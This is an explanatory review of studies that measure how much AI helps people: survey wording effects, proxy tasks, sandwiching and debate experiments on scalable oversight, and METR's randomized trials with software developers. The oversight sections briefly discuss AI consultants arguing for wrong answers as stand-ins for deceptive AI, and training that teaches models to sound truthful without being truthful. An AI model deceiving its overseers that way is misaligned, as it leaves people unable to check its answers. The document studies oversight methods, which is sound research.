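In these experiments, promising participants help from AI usually raised their expectations, though not with every description. Evidence that it improves their performance is weak. Von Felten and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed, with some studies finding faster reactions and others finding no change in errors.

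None of these imaginary AIs gave advice, which limits what we can learn from them about chatbots. Researchers can pretend that an AI is working in the background, but participants would spot a fake chatbot as soon as they asked it a question. People who expect a chatbot to be excellent may accept more of its answers, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Von Felten and colleagues mention an experiment in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how they took its advice. Expectations might also affect how cautious people are. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people who expected a lot from a sham technology made riskier decisions.

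Kloft and colleagues recommend testing a working AI against a sham one, which would help to show how much of the benefit comes from what the AI does. An employer may also want to count the benefit that comes from believing they have an AI, because staff will know they have one, and if that makes them work better, the employer gains for as long as the effect lasts. Expectations are a bigger problem when a study measures uplift by asking people how much the AI helped, since the puzzle solvers believed they had improved when they had not.

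### Changing the question

Researchers sometimes replace the task they care about with a proxy task that is easier to study. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this practice with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a given level. In one experiment, the proxy task was to predict the AI's decision after seeing the true fat content. In another, participants saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves.

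Both experiments used the same 24 pictures and two kinds of explanation. One kind showed four meals the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. People trusted and preferred the similar meals on the proxy task and the ingredient lists on the real task. On the real task, though, they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals.

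People making real decisions preferred the explanation that made mistakes harder to spot, so a team that relied on their preferences would have chosen it. The proxy task, in which people predicted the AI's answer, would have led a team to choose the explanation that was better for catching mistakes, but probably by luck. Buçinca and colleagues argue that making this prediction forces people to study the AI's explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore it.

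Besides the question, the experiments differed in what they showed people. One group saw the true fat content and the other saw a recommendation, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the wording. They are still good evidence that results from a proxy task may not carry over to the real task. In a third, in-person study, the researchers asked people to think aloud to reveal their reasoning, and concluded that this may have made them put more effort into their decisions.

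When a survey asks people about AI's effect on their work without measuring their performance, the answer can depend heavily on the question. In May 2026, METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. When METR asked how much AI had increased respondents' speed, the median answer was 3x. When it asked in three ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

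METR had expected a gap because people choose different tasks once AI makes some of them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up and four hours using AI to build a website. The website would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she would never have built it. Say it is worth as much to her project as six hours of her usual work.

| Question about her 40-hour week | Calculation | Answer |
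|---|---|---|
| How much longer would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | (36 + 120) / 40 | 3.9x |
| How much faster does AI make the tasks she would have done anyway? | 40 / 40 | 1x |
| How much more value does she produce? | (36 + 6) / 40 | 1.05x |

All three answers are correct, and someone asked only how much faster AI makes her could reasonably give either of the first two. METR expects speed to overstate value in general, although speed can understate value when AI makes a very valuable project possible.

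Even the questions about value produced inconsistent answers. One was how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "about half" to the second, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. The remaining question was how many copies of the person, without AI, the team would have to hire. METR had expected larger answers to this one because work is hard to divide among people, but it found no clear sign of that.

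The same people answered all these questions, so a difference between groups does not explain the gaps. Respondents could see that the questions were related and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The gaps might have been larger in separate surveys with one question each.

Changing the wording from value to speed affects the answers about as much as a year of reported change. On one of the value questions, the median rose from 1.3x for March 2025 to 2x for March 2026, about the same proportional increase as going from 2x for value to 3x for speed. A company that changed its survey question between two years could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a year of progress, or miss a year of progress altogether.

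None of these figures is a reliable measurement of productivity. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded much more often. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Developers in METR's earlier trial also overestimated their own speed-up.

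Records of people's work avoid some problems with memory, but researchers still have to decide which quantity to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that AI cut the time seven METR technical staff needed for AI-assisted tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The author believes the true increase in productivity was substantially lower, because a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI doesn't mean they produce ten times as much value.

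### Randomizing the wording

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different wordings in a trial that also compared a working AI with no AI. Kloft and colleagues came closest, but the AI they described to participants did nothing. Buçinca and colleagues changed the question between experiments, and METR asked everyone the same set of questions. It is therefore unknown how many points of measured uplift depend on wording.

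What participants are told could change the results a lot in some studies. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the doctors who use an ordinary chatbot to paste in the whole case. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the larger gain in the second GPT-4 trial that one instruction could produce.

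## An AI oversight experiment and its reanalysis

People supervising an AI that knows far more than they do may have no practical way to check its answers. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would let them judge those answers reliably. It matters because developers train AI models partly on people's ratings. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out that if raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training will teach models to sound truthful without being truthful.

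An influential 2022 experiment found that people chatting with an unreliable model did much better than either people or the model alone. A later analysis of the same conversations suggests that part of the gain came from a simple rule that would stop working with a better model.

### People with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wanted to study oversight before models could outperform people at most things. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. Participants then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the researchers use expert knowledge only at the end, to score those answers.

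One task used MMLU, the exam questions that Chang and colleagues later used in ChatBench. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes for each question. Questions in both tasks had four possible answers. The model was a chat assistant from Anthropic. It was given the story in the QuALITY task, but participants had to type in any information about the question that they wanted it to use.

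| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Uplift was 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the reading task. People with the model also beat the model alone, which is complementarity, but the size of their lead depends on the prompt. On the exam questions, they led the model by 18 points with a plain prompt and by 10 with the best prompt.

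### Where the gap came from

The time limit created most of the need for help on the reading task. Any fluent adult can answer these questions after reading the story, and untimed readers as a group score 94%, compared with 86% for the timed group with the model. A company whose staff have half an hour for each story would learn little from the 28-point uplift.

The choice of exam questions had a similar effect. Bowman and colleagues chose them because many require specialized knowledge that the model probably had and the participants probably lacked. The group working alone also couldn't search the web. These choices make sense for studying oversight, which needs a gap in knowledge, but they also leave a lot of room for uplift.

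Each task had five participants, one of whom scored far above the others without the model (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading). Bowman and colleagues then excluded these two people because they already had the skills that the model was supposed to supply. If the model would not have helped either of them, including them would reduce average uplift from 18 points to 15 on the exam questions and from 28 to 23 on the reading.

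Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. Bowman and colleagues call this a serious departure from sandwiching, because people no longer have to work out whether their method is reliable. The feedback doesn't seem to have raised scores much, since accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But people may learn how far to trust a model within a few questions, and comparing the two halves would not show this.

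The effect of pay is harder to judge. Participants earned at least $20 an hour however well they did, and everyone answered 100 questions with the model before answering another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues note that any learning would make the model look less useful, because the unaided round came second. Boredom would make it look more useful, especially without a bonus for correct answers. The researchers believe that everyone made a serious effort, and participants sent them pages of comments.

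### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

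Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Someone who does this can beat both the model and their own unaided score without ever judging whether the model is right.

Bowman and colleagues' scores allow a rough estimate of how much the rule could achieve. Let k be the share of questions a person knows the answer to, and suppose she guesses among the four options on the rest. Her unaided score is then k + (1 − k)/4. Setting this equal to 57.2% gives a k of about 0.43.

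Now give her a model that is right on a share m of all questions, and equally often on the ones she doesn't know. Following the rule, she scores

k + (1 − k)m

With m at 57.2%, this comes to 76%, close to the 75% that people scored. The rule's advantage over the model alone is k(1 − m), which shrinks as the model improves.

| Model alone | Person following the rule | Uplift over person alone | Gain over model alone |
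|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points | 18 points |
| 80% | 89% | 31 points | 9 points |
| 95% | 97% | 40 points | 2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 43 points | none |

Uplift more than doubles from the top row of the table to the bottom, even though the person gets no better at spotting the model's mistakes on questions she can't answer herself. A large uplift is therefore weak evidence that people can oversee a model.

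The gain over the model could also disappear sooner than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that people can answer some of the questions the model gets wrong. If the model correctly answers every question a person can, that person can't correct any of its mistakes, even if it is right only 80% of the time. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with a shrinking gain. Averaged over five subjects from the same set of exams, people using GPT-4o scored 75%, while GPT-4o alone scored 85%.

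The close match with the 2022 result doesn't prove that people followed the rule. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, which would lower the predicted score. People also tend to ask more about hard questions, so right answers would tend to follow shorter conversations under almost any strategy. Even when people got the answer right, they had typically sent four or five messages, which looks like more than asking once and copying. In the version of the paper presented at the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say only that the rule "likely contributed" to the results.

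The reading task, which had the larger uplift, is harder to explain this way. The number of messages was unrelated to accuracy in that task, and Recchia and colleagues argue that the rule would have been useless because nobody had time to read the story. The scores don't clearly support this argument. People alone scored 49%, well above the 25% they would get by guessing, so they must have found some answers by skimming. The same formula predicts 72% with the model, and the actual score was 77%.

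However, people working alone on the reading task reported an average confidence of only 38%, so they rarely felt they knew the answer. Participants' notes describe asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story to see whether it was real. This way of checking the model worked because they had the text to search.

### Two new experiments

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that people probably could not answer on their own. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

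In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Separately, half knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 points more accurate.

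People's first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the chat, they scored 69% without the two arguments and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. Overall, people using the model did worse than the model alone (p = 0.007), and knowing about the bonus made no clear difference.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly, which is worse than chance. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced together useful information from them, so some real oversight took place. Participants who saw both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, but this finding was exploratory, and their stated probabilities were less accurate overall.

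The researchers wanted more committed participants for the second experiment, so they hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. They also gave participants a way to check the AI. For each question, participants gave an estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave another estimate, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before deciding. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received six AI-written suggestions of what to look up.

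People with the suggestions scored 73% and people without them scored 74% (p = 0.19). Participants each did about 16 hours of research, but would have scored slightly higher by copying GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. A separate group of ten people who used only web search also scored 73%, so the uplift from GPT-4's answers was about one point. That estimate is uncertain because the web-search group was so small (a rough interval runs from −8 to 10 points) and the researchers did not assign it at random. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

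The researchers changed the pay and instructions partway through. The first wave of 67 people earned a flat $17.50 per question and had to keep checking the AI's claims until their 20 minutes were up. The second wave of 39 could stop early if they felt more research wouldn't help, and also earned $15 for almost every correct answer. The suggestions lowered accuracy in the first wave, from 74% to 72% (p = 0.027), but not in the second, where accuracy was 74% without them and 75% with them. A team that ran only the first wave would have reported that the suggestions lower accuracy. But the suggestions' effect differed by only about 3 points between the waves, which could be chance.

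The suggestions may have failed to help partly because they weren't very good. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what a person already believes. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer.

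Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would become less confident in wrong answers on average, even if an unlucky search sometimes made them reasonably more confident in one. Something therefore went wrong here, but confirmation bias may not be the only cause. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and the web may also mislead people without training in law or medicine on those questions. Asking people to do the same research without first seeing the AI's answer, and recording their confidence before and after, would help separate the two explanations.

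### Debates with human judges

Another proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested it in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. Experiments with human judges have reached opposite conclusions about whether it helps.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions from QuALITY and to support their case with quotations. Judges could also consult the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. The quotations raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

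The team thought debaters might need to answer each other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added counterarguments and gave judges five minutes for each decision, but the arguments still didn't help the judges answer the questions.

Michael and colleagues used similar questions, but their judges read only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

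Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The human judges' accuracies given below come from a survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

| Experiment | What judges could read | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one turn | Whole story for 90 seconds, plus quotations | Freelance writers | 68–72% | 72–74%, story and quotations |
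| Parrish, two turns | Whole story for up to 5 minutes, plus quotations | Freelance writers | 72% | 75%, story and quotations |
| Michael | Quotations only, for as many rounds as the judge chose | Mostly student debaters | 84% | 74%, one expert |
| Khan | The debate, but not the source text | AI models | 88% | 60%, no help |

(The ranges for the one-turn experiment cover three groups of questions. The two-turn figures come from the version with the weaker incentive to abstain.)

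The comparison conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and the best quotations, so the experiment measured what arguments add to evidence. Khan and colleagues' judges had neither in the comparison condition, so the 28-point gain includes the value of any evidence the debate revealed. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also gained most from seeing evidence without a verdict.

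Michael and colleagues asked whether a judge does better with two opposed experts than with one who may be lying. Judges who can't see the story depend on the expert to reveal the relevant evidence, and a dishonest expert can hide it. In 52% of the mistakes that judges made with a single human expert, the expert had obscured that evidence. An opposing expert can bring it out, though judges who can search the story themselves have less need of one.

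Reading time seems to matter less. Parrish and colleagues' pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave nearly the same accuracy, and the arguments still weren't useful in the later experiment, which allowed five minutes. But none of these limits was long enough to read a whole story. Michael and colleagues set no fixed limit, but deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round. A third of the wrong decisions in their human debates came from judges who stopped too early.

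Back-and-forth between debaters is also an unlikely explanation. According to the survey, letting Khan and colleagues' human judges comment between rounds had little effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that an AI judge was equally accurate in one-turn and two-turn debates.

The debaters' skill may matter more. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters and experts with GPT-4, debate no longer beat consultancy. They suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts didn't bring out its full ability. Khan and colleagues worked to make their AI debaters more persuasive. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

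How researchers reward judges can also change the results more than the debate does. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues first set the rewards so that judges did better to abstain when they were less than 60% sure, and later raised that threshold to 75%. Among judges who saw no arguments, correct answers at the second decision then fell from 75% to 67%, and wrong answers from 18% to 14%. The arguments changed neither share by more than about 3 percentage points.

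### An adviser that is usually right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper, notes that a person using an AI is often deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, and that debate's advantage was found in experiments where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Such a consultant is a useful stand-in for a deceptive AI, but most people use AI systems that are right more often.

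Suppose, for illustration, that judges are right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 58% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. If the consultant argues for each equally often, judges average 74%, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, which is lower than the 84% they score with debate. If the consultant argues for the right answer 90% of the time and the judges' two accuracy rates stay the same, they average 87%, which is higher than with debate. The two methods tie when the consultant argues for the right answer about 81% of the time.

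Open consultancy is the version in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Recchia and colleagues used it in their second experiment and recommend comparing new oversight methods against it. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading AI model as the consultant in which another method had outperformed it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after an AI debate or a consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. Debate led to more accurate judgments in both groups, though people with mainstream views benefited more. This extends the result from fictional stories to a subject on which judges start with strong opinions.

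*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it (p = 0.028). It also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value is 1.0, so the data don't really support that claim. Both results compare judgments before and after a debate, so they don't show how much people would have improved by simply thinking again.

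These experiments differ in several ways, so they can't show how much a single change to a method would alter its results. A separate question is whether oversight methods are stable, meaning that small changes in their inputs don't lead to very different outputs. The AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, proposes experiments with human participants to test this, and lists it among the questions on which the Institute knows of no earlier work.

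## METR's trials with software developers

METR asked software developers to bring work they already meant to do, whereas the oversight researchers chose every question their participants faced. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began that August, ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI. METR concluded that the second trial was no longer a reliable test, mainly because so many developers did not want to work without AI. This makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from better AI.

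### The developers' own tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The researchers recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

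Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split them into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The researchers assigned 25 early tasks by a slightly different method, which made no real difference to the result. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, a project that recreates most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. He completed 17 tasks and could use AI on eight of them.

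When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still search the web. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI not allowed.

The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. Screen recordings show that developers used no AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. Permission can slow developers down, even though they are free to ignore the AI, if they don't notice when using it wastes their time.

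### From minutes to a percentage

Developers timed themselves and counted only active work, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours. They included time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code, but not time spent waiting for the review. About 12% of tasks had no review by the end of the trial, so the researchers filled in the average post-review time for tasks in the same condition.

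Self-reported times could be wrong, so Becker and colleagues compared them with the screen recordings. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 24% by self-reported time and 25% by recording length.

The researchers then fitted this equation to all the tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which helps account for differences in task difficulty, and ε is the variation the equation leaves unexplained. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

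Simply dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a bigger apparent slowdown, of 34%. Part of this is due to chance, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI had longer forecasts (116 minutes on average, compared with 106). Adjusting for that in proportion reduces the 34% to about 22%. Using logarithms also changes the weighting. An increase from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as an increase from two hours to four, whereas long tasks dominate a plain average.

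With only 16 developers, the result also depends on who happened to take part. Allowing for this widens the interval somewhat, and the original interval only just excluded zero.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The projects were large, and the AI's output was often poor, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Few of these conditions hold for someone starting a small project in an unfamiliar language, and the researchers say AI might greatly speed up such work.

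The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about subgroups. At first, only one developer reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, and that developer appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including him moved the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero.

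### Feeling faster

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting average reductions of 39% and 38%.

The developers had some sense of which tasks suited AI. It slowed them down less on tasks where they expected to save more time, and did not slow them down on those where they forecast the largest savings, of 33% or more.

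Some developers said AI made the work feel easier, which might help explain why they thought they were faster, but others noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, perhaps for benefits other than speed.

People make a similar mistake on much simpler tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. They asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take and randomly assigned 1,001 people to do them alone or with GPT-4o. Some people both made predictions and did tasks. People expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

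People predicted that the tasks would take them 99 seconds alone, close to the actual 94, but they predicted 43 seconds with AI when it really took 86. They may have overlooked the time needed to write the prompt, which was more than half of the 86 seconds. On the easier version of each task, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without, partly because the study required everyone in the AI group to send at least one prompt, even to add two numbers.

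Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for each remaining task. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the remaining tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

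People sometimes underestimate the time they save, though. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which developers wrote a small, self-contained program with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard discount to people's estimates to get the measured effect.

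### A second trial with different results

METR (2026) started the follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers did more than 800 tasks. By then, many of them were using agents, AI systems such as Claude Code and Codex that can work on a programming task by themselves for some time. METR again had developers list their tasks before it randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI.

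| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI made a difference. The gap between returning and new developers could also easily be due to chance.

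These figures are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", which is true only of its size, because the sign changed from plus to minus. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) responds to posts that made the opposite mistake by claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

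METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but it also warns that the method is now unreliable.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. METR believes these developers expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, leaving them out makes the average time saving look too small. This may also have happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when one participant told Becker and colleagues afterwards that he probably wouldn't take part again because he would have to do some of his work without AI.

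Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the time saved by AI look too small.

The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made both problems worse because it compensated developers less for doing tasks more slowly than they could have. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it can't tell how much the pay cut contributed, because everyone in the follow-up got the lower rate.

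An invented example shows how much withholding tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. We know how much time AI would save on each one, and a negative number means it would add time.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | −10% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

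Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds tasks 8, 9 and 10, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13.2 with it, a saving of about 6%. (An equation like METR's, which uses logarithms, would give 37% for all ten tasks and 6% for the seven.)

METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. The bias can still be large, though, because a few tasks can account for most of the time saved. Here, three of the ten tasks are missing, and they account for 4.2 of the 5 hours saved.

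The size and direction of the error depend on how well developers can predict how much AI will help with each task. If this developer had poor judgment and withheld tasks 2, 3 and 8, the measured saving would rise to 29%. In the 2025 trial, however, developers' forecasts picked out the tasks where AI slowed them least, so the follow-up probably lost tasks with above-average savings.

An outside reanalysis of the follow-up data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), points the same way. It found a time saving of 6% over all tasks, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying several in search of a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller. The analysis gives no uncertainty intervals.

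TFD then made a rough estimate of how the missing work would have changed the result. It assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, that the missing tasks were like those with large forecast time savings, and that every missing developer saved as much time as the participant who gained most, an estimated 25%. The overall saving would then be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean high and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because a task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two has a saving of 90%, and no trial can measure how common such tasks are if nobody submits them.

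### Tasks left undone

Developers who refuse to take part, or who withhold a task, do so before random assignment. The comparison is therefore still fair for the developers and tasks that remain, but the result applies only to them. It may be irrelevant to an employer whose staff would never do certain jobs without AI.

Dropping a task after the coin flip is worse, because the two groups of tasks are then no longer alike. In the follow-up, some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on tasks that turned out to be unexpectedly long, the average time for completed no-AI tasks would be too low, and AI would look less useful than it was. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would not fix this, because they had not foreseen the difficulty. If they mostly dropped short, boring tasks, AI could look more useful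 than it was.

The problem seems to have been smaller in 2025. That year, three developers left a total of seven no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left a total of six AI-allowed tasks unfinished. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their tasks.

The quality of the work might also have differed with and without AI. Some developers in the follow-up reported that AI changed the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests take time, so AI could appear to slow developers down because they did a more thorough job. If AI led them to write worse code faster, the time saved would overstate its benefit.

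### Timing work when agents run in parallel

Someone using an agent can give it a task, do something else while it works, and come back to check the result. Some developers told METR that it was hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked this way.

Suppose a task takes a developer an hour without an agent. With one, she spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on another task for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends 10 minutes checking its code. The measured saving is zero if she records the time from start to finish, but 40 minutes if she records only her active time, as the 2025 instructions asked.

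Active time is the better measure of her effort, but it can miss time lost to switching between tasks. If switching makes the second task take 10 minutes longer, the agent's true saving is 30 minutes, but the extra 10 minutes will be recorded under the second task. If she couldn't use AI on that task, the no-AI condition will look slower than it should and the benefit of AI will look too large. The follow-up may therefore contain both kinds of error, since start-to-finish timing hides gains from AI and active timing can exaggerate them.

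METR's analysis of coding transcripts handles the overlap differently, by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each window once if the person typed at least one message, however many agents they were using. Of the seven METR staff whose transcripts it covers, the one with the largest time saving ran about 2.3 agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a trial that tests one task at a time could underestimate how much agents help people who run several.

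The transcripts have no control condition, so a language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Its estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. Several staff members also estimated how much time they had saved, and all their estimates were lower than the model-based ones. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI helped them more than the measured times showed. Here, the staff members' estimates may be more accurate than the model-based ones, since the model tended to overestimate how long people would take without AI.

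### Better tools or a different experiment

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two trials. Returning developers took 0.82 times as long on tasks with AI as on tasks without it, compared with 1.19 times for all the developers in 2025. The ratio fell by 31%, with a rough interval of 5% to 50% that treats the trials as independent.

Better tools could have caused this. The missing developers and tasks probably made AI look less helpful than it was, and METR reasons roughly that the real improvement was therefore even larger. That may well be right, but the two trials also differed in ways that could make AI look better without any improvement in the tools.

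Six of the 16 original developers did not return, and METR does not report how much AI had slowed the other ten in 2025. If AI had slowed the six the most, some of the change in results would come from their absence. Developers had also had months to practice using AI, and the gain from practice is real but does not come from a better model. Some said that with agents they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited AI's strengths, so the follow-up might show a larger time saving because the work had changed.

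The projects also changed for the new developers. The 2025 results suggest that AI should help more on small, new projects than on large, old ones, so some of the new developers might have gained from AI even with early-2025 tools.

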